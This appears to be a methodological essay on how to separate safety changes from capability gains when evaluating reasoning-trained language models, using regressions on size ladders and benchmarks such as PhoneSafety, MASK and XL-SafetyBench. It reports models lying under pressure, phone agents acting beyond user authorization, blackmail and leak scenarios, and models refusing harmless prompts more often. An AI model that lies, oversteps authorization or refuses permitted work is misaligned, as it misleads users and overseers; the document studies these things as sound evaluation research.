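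Published values are still of little use for a before-and-after comparison. A developer's own checkpoints will not be in the database, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so it can't be used to compare one model with its reasoning on and off. Values may also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data, according to its *FAQ*.

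Fitting a new index to the ladder is a poor alternative, because five models and three benchmarks yield only 15 scores from which to estimate nine numbers (five capabilities, three difficulties and three steepnesses, less two that only set the scale). It makes more sense to take the difficulties and steepnesses from a large fit and estimate only the capabilities, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does to produce separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. The analyst then has to score the benchmarks as Epoch AI does, which includes rescaling multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero.

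Steep benchmarks dominate an index fitted with these parameters. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same difficulty (145.4), but WeirdML is less steep (0.08). A model that scores 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML has an index of about 140 on either test. If training raises the ARC-AGI score to 48%, the level expected at 145, and the WeirdML score doesn't change, a least-squares fit to the two scores gives about 144. If instead the WeirdML score rises to 49%, its expected level at 145, and the ARC-AGI score doesn't change, the fit gives about 141. A gain in mathematics could therefore count almost fully or hardly at all, depending on the steepness of the mathematics benchmark.

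Like the other composites, the index reduces a model to one number. Ho and colleagues call this a simplification and found exceptions, such as Claude models that did better on a coding benchmark than their capability predicted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same relative strength in software across most generations of Claude, although in two recent models the mathematics index was within one point of the general index. On a ladder, comparing the mathematics and general indices is a quick test for uneven training. If the mathematics index rises by ten points and the general index by two, a single number describes the trained models badly.

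### Contaminated mathematics scores

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. Ho and colleagues looked for a related problem, developers tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. They estimated capabilities separately from nine benchmarks on which a major developer had reported results and from ten on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, compared with frontier progress of about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, so the difference was not statistically significant. This is only mild reassurance, because a published result is weak evidence of tuning and the analysis did not separately examine models that had just been trained on mathematics.

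The danger is more direct after reasoning RL on mathematics. Huan and colleagues took some of their training problems from the MATH collection, which is also the source of the 500 problems in MATH500. Even if none of those 500 was in the training set, the model had practiced on similar problems. It gained 42.7 points on the 2024 AIME contest but 28.7 on the 2025 one, which had less time to end up in the base model's training data. The gap might indicate contamination, but the 2025 problems might also have been harder, and each year has only 30 of them.

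An inflated mathematics gain makes the adjustment too large. If half of the 1.5 standard deviations in the three-benchmark example came from familiarity with the test, capability would predict 1.25 more refusals instead of 2.5, and the adjusted change should be 4.75 instead of 3.5. Memorization can also make the adjustment too small. A base model that has memorized many of the answers starts near the top of the benchmark and has little room to improve, so the analyst will underestimate the capability gain.

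If a mathematics benchmark was a training target, it is better to replace it with mathematics problems from another source, preferably ones published after the base model's training data was collected. Dropping mathematics altogether would leave something close to the knowledge-only score, which doesn't measure the ability that the training improved.

### Rules for the comparison

The analyst should choose the benchmarks, weights and prompts before seeing any safety results. In the example, the adjusted change ranges from 0 to 6 depending on a choice that the analyst could easily defend afterwards, whichever option they picked.

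The averages, standard deviations and weights should come from models outside the comparison, ideally from other families with a similar range of ability. If the analyst using the three benchmarks had instead calculated these values from equal numbers of untrained and trained models, the training would have widened the spread of mathematics scores and weakened their correlation with the other two benchmarks. The same gain would have raised the capability score by 0.65 instead of 0.87, and the predicted number of refusals would have been 2.0 instead of 2.5.

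Each model should take the tests with the same prompts, thinking mode and token limit before and after training. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often depend heavily on such details. A token limit that suits the untrained models may cut off the trained models' longer answers. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens in their tests by default, twice their training limit. If a base model often fails to answer in the required form, giving both versions a few worked examples in the prompt will remove part of the false gain from training.

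The same benchmark should not measure both general capability and safety in a regression. Huan and colleagues counted HaluEval, which tests for hallucination, among their general tests. That was reasonable for their purpose, but in a study of truthfulness, controlling for HaluEval would remove part of the improvement being studied. The same caution applies to GPQA, which Ren and colleagues treated as a safety benchmark.

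Finally, the analyst should report the adjusted change under at least two indices, one with fresh mathematics problems and one without mathematics. A mathematics-only score is also useful as an extreme case. If the adjusted change is clearly positive even with that score, the conclusion does not depend on the choice of index. If the change is positive with the composites but disappears with mathematics alone, as in the example, the result depends on whether getting better at mathematics should by itself make a model refuse more, and the analyst should say so.

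## Choosing safety measures that do not reward inability

An agent can avoid harm simply because it is unable to act, as AutoGLM did on the phone test. Regressing the safety score on a capability score corrects for this only if inability on the safety test falls consistently as the capability score rises, and that relationship may not hold after reasoning RL.

Suppose agents of every size on an untrained ladder choose the safe action in 75% of the cases where they take a relevant action. Larger agents take relevant actions more often. For each point of capability, the rate of relevant actions rises by 1.2 percentage points, so the rate of unsafe actions rises by 0.3 points. One agent takes a relevant action in 80% of risky cases, so it acts unsafely in 20% and gets a safety score of 80. Reasoning RL raises its capability score by 10, but the agent now writes so much that it often runs out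 of tokens before acting. It takes a relevant action in only 60% of risky cases and still chooses safely in 75% of those, so it acts unsafely in 15% of all risky cases.

The safety score rose from 80 to 85, while the regression line predicts a fall to 77, so the adjusted change is +8, compared with a raw change of +5. The agent's choices are no safer than before, so controlling for capability has made the error larger.

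The analyst could add inability to the regression as another predictor, but a ladder of five models has too few data points for that. It would also require measuring inability on the safety test itself, and an analyst with that measurement can split the safety score into competence and conduct instead. RMS calibration error has this split built into its formula, but few other safety measures do, so the test usually has to record competence and conduct separately.

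### Three outcomes for phone agents

PhoneSafety, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, does this for phone agents. People carried out planned tasks on real Android phones, producing 4,512 recorded sessions in more than 130 Chinese apps. The benchmark uses 700 moments from these sessions when the next action decides whether the session stays safe. In the largest groups, the agent should ask for confirmation (221 moments), should refuse a harmful instruction (195) or could do more than the user authorized (170). The rest involve deceptive screens or unnecessary permissions.

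The benchmark specifies a safe and an unsafe action for each moment. The agent receives the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and proposes one action. An action that matches neither the safe nor the unsafe one counts as no useful action. The main results cover the 684 moments that a program can score.

Two rates then separate competence from conduct:

relevant-action rate = (safe actions + unsafe actions) / all cases

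conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions)

AutoGLM 9B took 130 safe actions and 65 unsafe ones, and did nothing useful in the other 489 cases. Its relevant-action rate is 195/684, or 28.5%, and its conditional safety is 130/195, or 66.7%. The rate of unsafe actions is the relevant-action rate times the share of relevant actions that are unsafe, so for AutoGLM it is 28.5% × 33.3% = 9.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly the same rate, 72.4% × 14.3% = 10.4%, because it takes relevant actions more often but a smaller share of them are unsafe.

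| Agent | General ability | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 |
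| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

All figures are percentages. General ability is the agent's success rate on 7,168 ordinary steps from the same collection of sessions.

Regression would help little with these results. Across the eight agents, the correlation between general ability and the rate of unsafe actions is about 0.01, so the regression line is almost flat and predicts an unsafe rate of 21% to 22% for every agent. The unsafe rates of AutoGLM and Gemini are 11.5 and 11.3 points below their predictions. After the adjustment, an agent that usually does nothing useful still looks as safe as one that usually makes the safe choice.

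Counting only the safe actions is no solution, because that rate penalizes inability. It correlates with general ability at 0.62.

Tang and colleagues found that general ability has a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with the relevant-action rate but only 0.239 with conditional safety. They conclude that general ability is a poor guide to safe choices. However, this contrast depends heavily on one agent, AutoGLM. Among the other seven agents, the correlations are 0.79 and 0.71, so the more able agents also tended to choose more safely.

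Comparisons between agents of similar ability are more convincing. Kimi 2.5 and MAI-UI 8B have the same general score, but conditional safety is 60.3% for Kimi and 37.9% for MAI-UI. The safety gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 is even larger, although Tang and colleagues scored Claude's clicks more leniently on the general test because its coordinates were systematically off.

### What conditional safety leaves out

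A weakness of conditional safety is that each agent's rate covers a different set of cases. Of AutoGLM's 195 relevant actions, 80 were in confirmation cases, and all were safe. Another 95 were responses to harmful instructions, and only 31 were safe. AutoGLM's overall conditional safety of 66.7% is mostly an average of these two very different results. AutoGLM took no relevant action in 102 cases that required precise clicks, so its conditional safety there is undefined.

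Training can lower an agent's conditional safety without making it less safe on any case it could already handle. Suppose an agent takes a relevant action in 50 easy cases before training and chooses safely in 45 of them, or 90%. After training, it makes the same choices in those cases but can also act in 50 harder ones, where it chooses safely 30 times. Its conditional safety falls to 75%. The analyst should therefore also compare the two versions on the cases where both took a relevant action, and report how many such cases there are.

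Agents that take no useful action are not always unable to do so, either. When Tang and colleagues changed the instructions to let agents proceed without asking when the user had already authorized the action, Claude's rate of no useful action rose from 38.0% to 51.5% on a set of 200 cases, although its abilities had not changed. Some of the unmatched actions were also reasonable. In 98 cases across the eight agents, the agent asked the user what to do when the specified safe action was a particular click or other on-screen action. Counting these as safe barely changes the correlations (0.873 and 0.192).

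### Separating honesty from knowledge

A truthfulness test can reward knowledge, just as a harmlessness test rewards inability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Safetywashing*, therefore compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure, and makes a separate comparison with the facts.

Each of the 1,500 examples is built around a proposition, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The researchers ask the model about it neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to assert the opposite, for example by requesting publicity material for a mammoth exhibit. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the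 claims.

A model lies if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is honest if the two agree. A model that believes a false claim and states it is honest but inaccurate. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so cases where the model avoids the question or has no consistent belief also count toward the score.

The classification seems fairly reliable. It agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had made a clear claim.

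Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but to lie more often under pressure (a rank correlation of −59.9% with the honesty score). Part of the negative correlation reflects small models' inability, because a model with no consistent belief can't be shown to contradict it. Llama 3.2 1B lied least of all the models tested, in 13.1% of cases, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% and had an accuracy of 23.0%.

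The full results include seven sizes of Qwen2.5, so we can see where inability matters. The last column is the number of honest answers divided by the total number of honest answers and lies.

| Size | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.8 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 50.8 |
| 1.5B | 28.8 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 48.9 |
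| 3B | 46.8 | 30.7 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| 7B | 51.6 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 32.1 | 61.0 | 42.6 |
| 14B | 64.4 | 26.5 | 47.7 | 25.8 | 52.3 | 35.7 |
| 32B | 63.7 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 27.4 | 56.1 | 39.5 |
| 72B | 66.0 | 23.2 | 49.2 | 27.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 |

Between 0.5B and 3B, the honesty score falls by 18 points, but the honest share falls by only three. Most of the drop in the score comes from the small models' failure to make clear or consistent claims. Between 3B and 72B, the score and the share both fall by about 15 points, so the larger models seem more likely to lie when they make a clear claim.

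The honest share is not ideal either, because it ignores evasion. A model that declines to take a position under pressure has avoided lying, and training might aim for that. A better measure drops only the cases without a consistent belief and counts evasions as non-lies. When Ren and colleagues used this measure, the negative correlation with compute became weaker. On a stricter version, in which a single lie in ten attempts counts against the model, the correlation disappeared. The claim that scale alone did not make these models more honest has better support in their data than the claim that it made them less honest.

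### Newer MASK results

Some recent models lie much less. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, the top honesty scores are about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking enabled scores 95.3%. Many earlier models score near 50%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026) gives scores of about 45% for Meta's Code World Model, similar scores for most comparison models, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The report uses a normalized score, presumably leaving out cases where the model has no belief.

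*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, an individual researcher's preview that gives no figures, describes a similar split. Most of its seven newer models follow the earlier trend of honesty falling as compute rises, but two are far more honest than that trend predicts. The correlation of −59.9% therefore describes models released up to early 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

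Honesty scores can also change while size stays fixed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The baseline is close to the 55.1% rate of not lying in Ren and colleagues' figures, and far from their 24.7% rate of explicit honesty, so the improvement may include many evasive answers.

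A good MASK score also does not guarantee honesty in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as impostors in a social deduction game and finds no statistically significant relationship. This is weak evidence either way, because there are so few models and the game is so different from MASK.

### When a judge mistakes incoherence for harm

Inability can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found this effect in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. They gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts and had Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content, judge the responses.

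One of the training sets was ARC, a collection of school science questions with one-letter answers (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). After training on it, some models also gave one-letter answers to the safety prompts. Llama Guard labeled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the 4B Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the 8B one. A reader who saw only these figures would conclude that training on science questions had severely weakened the models' safety training.

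The mistake can also affect the evaluation of a remedy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, a method that limits how far fine-tuning can move a model away from its safety training. With SafeLoRA's safest settings, the 4B model's harm rate after ARC training was only 4.5%. SafeLoRA also kept the model's answers more coherent, so an unknown part of the apparent safety gain comes from Llama Guard being able to judge more of them properly.

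The researchers recommend always measuring the perplexity of the responses, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model (here GPT-2). High perplexity often indicates incoherence, and among versions of the 4B model, perplexity rose with the harm rate. But a response that repeats one sentence over and over can have low perplexity, so an analyst should also read a random sample of responses from every rung, without knowing which come from the trained models.

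The choice of judge matters even for coherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a judge that scores only whether a response complies with the request. After models were trained on general instructions, compliant responses were usually more common than harmful ones, since a model can respond to an unsafe request without giving dangerous help. For the 1B Llama model, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions as training continued. The choice of prompts can also reverse a result. After training on school mathematics, the 8B Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

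Reasoning RL changes the form of a model's responses, though it seldom reduces them to one-letter answers. Judge errors mostly cancel out in the comparison if they are equally common before and after training. If the judge makes more errors on the new form, the difference appears as a safety change. An error rate of 14%, like that of the MASK judge, is more than high enough to allow a false change of five points.

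### Checks at every rung

Before fitting a regression, the analyst should run four checks on each model, before and after training. These checks require little more than the saved responses and one extra set of prompts.

The analyst should first measure the share of valid answers, which are coherent responses that address the request, including refusals. The analyst should report this share beside the safety score, along with the score among valid answers alone. Leaving out a model that gives too few valid answers hides the problem. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), for example, omits a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B from one benchmark's results because the model had difficulty producing the required format. In a series of five models, omitting one removes a fifth of the data, and the missing model is probably the one that training changed most.

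Analysts should count truncated reasoning separately, because a higher token limit may fix it. In the example from the first section, the 3B model's refusals rose from 62 to 69 per 100 harmful requests, and the regression line predicted 68. If eight of those 69 responses reached the token limit and the grader recorded them as refusals, the model refused 61 of the other 92 requests. That is 66.3%, almost two points below the line instead of one point above it. The analyst should rerun the eight requests with a higher limit. If that is impossible, the result is a range from 61 to 69 refusals, depending on how many of the eight responses would have ended in refusal.

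A model can also raise its safety score by refusing more of everything. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in the Canadian study, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, so their harm rates would not reveal whether a model refuses everything. Suppose the 3B model refused 5 of 100 harmless prompts before training and 12 afterwards. That increase of seven would equal the increase on harmful requests, which would suggest that the model had become more likely to refuse any request and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

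Finally, the scores need room to move in both directions. A model that already refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests can gain at most two points from training. Models at the ceiling also flatten the regression line. If the two largest models on the untrained ladder both score near 100, the capability slope will be too small for the smaller models, and their adjusted changes will be too large. At the floor, if a model fails nearly every item because it doesn't understand the task, its score doesn't measure its conduct. It is best to choose items on which most of the untrained models score between about 10% and 90%, before looking at any results from the trained models.

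## Fitting the regression on a size ladder

The analyst needs two versions of the model at each size, one saved just before reasoning RL and one just after, and runs the same capability and safety tests on both. The analyst then estimates the capability slope from the versions saved before RL.

The table gives scores for an invented ladder. Capability is a composite score from 0 to 100, computed from benchmarks the analyst chose beforehand. A and B are two unrelated safety properties, each scored as the percentage of test items passed.

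| Rung | Capability before | Capability after | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30 | 34 | 52 | 53 | 62 | 57 |
| 2 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 59 | 61 | 55 |
| 3 | 50 | 62 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 54 |
| 4 | 60 | 74 | 64 | 70 | 59 | 52 |
| 5 (largest) | 70 | 84 | 68 | 74 | 58 | 51 |

At every size, property A improved (by 4.2 points on average) and property B got worse (by 6.2 points on average). Capability rose by 10.4 points on average, from 4 at the smallest size to 14 at the two largest.

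### Why each rung needs its own "before"

Comparing a developer's reasoning models with its ordinary chat models is a poor substitute for using the untrained versions, because reasoning and chat models usually differ in more than reasoning. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) retracts one of its own findings for this reason. Reasoning models had scored about two points lower than their chat siblings on a measure of restraint in giving advice, but the gap disappeared when the experimenters switched reasoning on and off within one model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was −0.235, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.543 to +0.025. Switching reasoning on and off does not test the effect of training, but the result shows that a two-point gap between sibling models can come from something other than their reasoning.

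Two checkpoints of the same model can also differ in too many ways. Latif and colleagues compared training stages of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes intermediate versions. Its branches had different training data and objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. A clean test requires two checkpoints that differ only by reasoning RL.

### Plotting the scores and subtracting the prediction

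Before fitting the regression, the analyst should plot safety against capability on a separate graph for each property, with an arrow from each model's position before training to its position after. On the invented ladder, the arrows for A start on a rising line and run roughly along it. The arrows for B start on a slightly falling line and point steeply downwards. A plot also shows problems that a fitted slope hides, such as a curve in the untrained scores or a single rung that determines the whole line.

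The analyst then calculates the capability slope of the untrained models. For each rung, the analyst multiplies the capability score's distance from its average by the safety score's distance from its average. The slope is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the squared capability distances. For A, the capability distances are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the safety distances are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The products add up to 400 and the squares to 1,000, so the slope is 0.4. The slope for B is −0.1.

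Multiplying the slope by each rung's capability gain gives the predicted change, and the raw change minus the predicted change is the adjusted change.

| Rung | Capability gain | A raw | A predicted | A adjusted | B raw | B predicted | B adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −5 | −0.4 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 8 | +3 | +3.2 | −0.2 | −6 | −0.8 | −5.2 |
| 3 | 12 | +5 | +4.8 | +0.2 | −6 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
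| 4 | 14 | +6 | +5.6 | +0.4 | −7 | −1.4 | −5.6 |
| 5 | 14 | +6 | +5.6 | +0.4 | −7 | −1.4 | −5.6 |
| Average | 10.4 | +4.2 | +4.16 | +0.04 | −6.2 | −1.04 | −5.16 |

Capability accounts for practically all of the improvement in A. It accounts for only about one of the six points lost on B.

A trained model's adjusted change can differ from its height above the line. The two are equal here because the untrained scores lie exactly on the line, which real scores won't do. In the refusal example from the first section, the 7B model made 70 refusals before training, two more than the line predicted, and 75 after training, one more than predicted. It is still above the line, but its adjusted change is −1 because its height above the line fell from two to one.

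The predictions for the two largest rungs need some caution because they assume that the line continues straight beyond the data. Reasoning RL raised these rungs' capability scores to 74 and 84, while the untrained line ends at 70. Averaging only the three rungs that stayed within the range gives −0.2 for A and −4.9 for B, so the conclusions don't depend on that assumption.

### The regression equations

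The same analysis can be written as one regression on all ten scores:

safety(i, t) = a(i) + b × capability(i, t) + d × trained(t) + error(i, t)

Here i is the rung, from 1 to 5, and t is the time of testing, before or after reasoning RL. The other symbols are:

- a(i) is the rung intercept, a constant for each model size that covers everything about it that training leaves unchanged, such as its number of parameters.
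- b is the capability slope.
- trained(t) is 0 before reasoning RL and 1 after it.
- d is the training effect, the change in safety that remains when capability is held constant.
- error(i, t) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, including chance variation in the test.

Constants like a(i), which statisticians call *fixed effects*, give each rung its own starting level of safety, while b and d are the same for all rungs.

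With two tests per rung, the analyst can get rid of the intercepts by subtraction. The equation for a rung after training contains a(i) and d, and the equation before training contains a(i) but not d. Subtracting the earlier equation from the later one leaves the paired form:

change in safety(i) = d + b × change in capability(i) + change in error(i)

This is a simple regression of safety changes on capability changes, and its intercept is the training effect. It gives exactly the same b and d as the ten-score regression. The ten-score regression estimates seven numbers (five intercepts, b and d) from ten scores, and the paired regression estimates two from five changes, so both leave only three degrees of freedom for judging how uncertain the estimates are.

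For property A, the paired regression gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1.0. For B, the slope is about −0.18 and the intercept about −4.3. The intercepts differ from the adjusted changes of +0.04 and −5.16 in the table above, even though both methods use the same scores.

### Why the two methods disagree

The two methods estimate the slope from different comparisons. The subtraction method estimates it from models of different sizes before reasoning RL, then applies it to the capability gains from RL. In the paired regression, the rung intercepts absorb the differences between sizes, so the slope depends only on whether the rungs that gained more capability also changed more in safety.

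For A, safety improved more on the rungs that gained more capability. The rung that gained 4 capability points improved by 1 point in safety, and the two that gained 14 improved by 6. Each additional point of capability therefore came with half a point of safety, slightly more than the 0.4 among untrained models. Capability from reasoning RL may bring more safety than capability from size, or the training may have a larger effect of its own on larger models, which also happened to gain more capability. Five pairs of scores are too few to tell which explanation is right.

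Once the analyst has a slope, the average training effect follows from it:

d = average change in safety − b × average change in capability

The average capability gain is 10.4, so raising the slope by 0.1 lowers the estimated effect by 1.04 points. This is the entire difference between the two results for A.

The paired intercept also has a weakness, because it relies on extrapolation. It estimates the safety change for a model whose capability stayed the same, but every rung gained at least 4 points, so the regression has to extend its line down to a gain of 0. It would be a mistake to report the estimate of −1.0 for A as harm caused by the training, since all five models became safer.

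One compromise is to keep the training term but replace the five rung intercepts with a single one. This fits two parallel lines, one through the untrained models and one through the trained models, and measures the vertical distance between them.

| How the analyst estimates the slope | A slope | A training effect | B slope | B training effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models only | 0.40 | +0.04 | −0.10 | −5.16 |
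| Two parallel lines | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −5.04 |
| Changes on changes | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.18 | −4.32 |

The parallel lines give nearly the same result as the untrained models, because the sizes differ in capability much more than the gains differ from each other. The regression still needs the training term. Fitting a single line through all ten scores for B gives a slope of −0.16 instead of −0.10, because this counts part of the damage from training as an effect of capability.

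B's safety loss remains under every method. The rung that gained only 4 capability points lost 5 safety points, and the rungs that gained 10 more capability points than that lost only 2 more safety points. For capability to explain the whole loss, the slope would have to be −6.2 / 10.4, or about −0.6. That is six times as steep as the slope among untrained models and more than three times as steep as the slope among the changes. The same calculation for A gives 0.404, which is almost exactly A's slope among untrained models. This break-even slope is worth reporting because readers who distrust the estimated slope can judge whether the required one is plausible.

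The untrained slope is the better main estimate on a ladder like this. It uses capability scores that span 40 points, while the gains span only 10, and it doesn't require a guess about a model that gained nothing. The analyst should still report the paired estimate next to it. If only one of the two estimates shows a sizeable effect, the ladder is not enough to tell whether there is one. With real scores, chance variation would make both slopes less precise, especially the paired one.

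### Size and capability rise together

A deeper problem with the untrained slope is that larger models are more capable almost by definition. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families and used the first principal component as a measure of general capability. Within each family, this score rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of the variance. If a family's models all train on the same amount of text, their compute differs only because of their size, so a rung's capability score adds little information beyond its parameter count.

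Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found the same problem in a larger collection of benchmark results. Standard methods for extracting capabilities from the results mostly recovered model size. In his alternative, size predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict benchmark scores with some measurement error. This method predicted results on new benchmarks better than methods based on principal components, but it needs far more models than a single ladder provides.

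Adding size as another predictor will not help. If size explains 90% of the variance in capability, the standard error of the capability slope is about three times as large as it would be if the two were unrelated, and at 99% it is ten times as large.

On the invented ladder, the effects of capability and size can't be separated at all. Suppose each rung has three times as many parameters as the one below it. The untrained scores for A then fit two explanations perfectly. Safety may rise by 0.4 for each point of capability, or by 4 each time the model triples in size, regardless of capability. The second pattern could happen if the developer gave its larger models more safety training.

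These explanations imply very different results for reasoning RL, which raises capability without changing model size. If only capability matters, the capability gain should have raised A by 4.16 points, leaving an adjusted change of 0.04. If only size matters, the capability gain should not have raised A, and the whole 4.2-point increase should be attributed to other effects of the training. The usual adjusted change therefore assumes that size affects safety only through capability.

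The paired regression compares each model with itself, which removes size as a direct influence. It offers some support for the capability explanation of A, because the rungs with larger capability gains improved more. But the larger models also had the larger capability gains (the correlation between a rung's position on the ladder and its capability gain is 0.95). The pattern would be more convincing if some of the small models had also gained a lot of capability.

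An analyst who controls the training can make capability vary separately from size by training the models for different lengths of time, or by saving several checkpoints during each run. Within a run, size stays fixed while capability rises. The number of training steps also rises, so this doesn't isolate capability completely.

### Removing group means

Rung intercepts are one case of a more general method that subtracts each group's average before estimating a relationship. *Repeated Measures Correlation* applies it to people measured several times, fitting parallel lines with a shared slope and a separate intercept for each person. In a hypothetical example with ten people and five measurements each, the correlation within people is 0.96, while the correlation between their averages is 0.13. *rmcorrShiny*, which describes a free tool for the calculation, warns that treating repeated measurements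 as independent will probably produce misleading results. For the same reason, ten scores from five rungs should not be treated as ten independent observations.

Removing group means can also make a relationship vanish, as it did in *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark tests whether models resist harmful requests adapted to ten countries, each in its main language. One Korean request, for example, concerns fraud involving the large deposits that tenants pay in Korea. The researchers also gave ten leading models the same 500 questions in every language from Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam. Each of the 100 combinations of model and language therefore had an exam score and an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

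Across the 100 combinations, exam scores and attack success had a correlation of −0.47. The models come from developers with very different approaches to safety, so this correlation doesn't show that better command of a language makes a model safer in it. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 98.8% of the time against Mistral Large 3, a difference far too large for language ability to explain.

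Choi and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's average and each language's average from both measures. For example, GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 63.8% in Arabic. Its average across languages was 47.1%, the average for Arabic across models was 57.0%, and the overall average was 44.8%. Subtracting the first two averages and adding back the overall average gives 63.8 − 47.1 − 57.0 + 44.8 = 4.5, so GPT-5.4 was 4.5 points less safe in Arabic than expected from these averages.

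After this step, the correlation between exam scores and attack success was −0.03. The benchmark also measures whether models notice cultural taboos hidden in ordinary requests, and the correlation between that measure and exam scores fell from +0.84 to +0.23. Nearly all of the apparent link between language ability and resistance to attack came from differences between whole models or whole languages.

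Language ability could still affect safety despite this result. The average exam score was 89.2% in English and between 84.4% and 87.7% in the other nine languages, so there was little variation to study. A score based on 500 questions also has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is large relative to these differences and pushes the correlation towards zero. Choi and colleagues add that they can't separate the effect of a language from that of its country, because they tested only one language per country.

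On the invented ladder, the same procedure removes each rung's average and the averages before and after training. The residuals give the slopes of the paired regression, 0.5 for A and −0.18 for B, with correlations of +1.00 and −0.94. B's correlation is nearly perfect even though capability explains less than two of the 6.2 points lost.

An analyst with ladders from several families should give each family its own intercept, and preferably its own slope. Ruan and colleagues allow families to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, as does *Sloth* (2024), a method for predicting benchmark results across families. Both assume that a given level of capability leads to similar benchmark results in every family. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary tasks but risky for safety. Wang and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios,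 and correlated this with capability separately for each developer. The rank correlation was +0.71 for Anthropic's models, +0.59 for OpenAI's, −0.90 for the Qwen models and −1.00 for Mistral's. Each correlation rests on only four to eight models, so the exact values mean little, but the differences between developers are a good reason not to apply one developer's slope to another.

### When a straight line does not fit

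A straight line works well on the invented ladder because all the scores lie between 51 and 74. It works badly near 0 or 100, where scores can't fall or rise much further. Suppose five untrained models with the same capability scores as before pass 73.1%, 81.8%, 88.1%, 92.4% and 95.3% of the items on a safety test. The best straight line rises by 0.55 points per point of capability. If the largest model gains 14 capability points, the line predicts that its safety score will rise by 7.7 points, to an impossible 103%.

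The usual remedy is the logit scale, which replaces a proportion p with ln(p / (1 − p)). This turns 50% into 0, 73.1% into 1 and 95.3% into 3. Equal steps on the logit scale represent smaller changes in percentage points as the score approaches 0% or 100%. Ruan and colleagues use this transformation to relate capability to benchmark error rates, which tend to follow an S-shaped curve.

On the logit scale, the five scores in this example become 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, which lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.05. A gain of 14 capability points takes the largest model from 3.0 to 3.7, or 97.6%, so the predicted increase is 2.3 points instead of 7.7. If the trained model scored 97.6%, a straight line fitted to the raw percentages would show a loss of 5.4 points, while the logit fit would show no effect.

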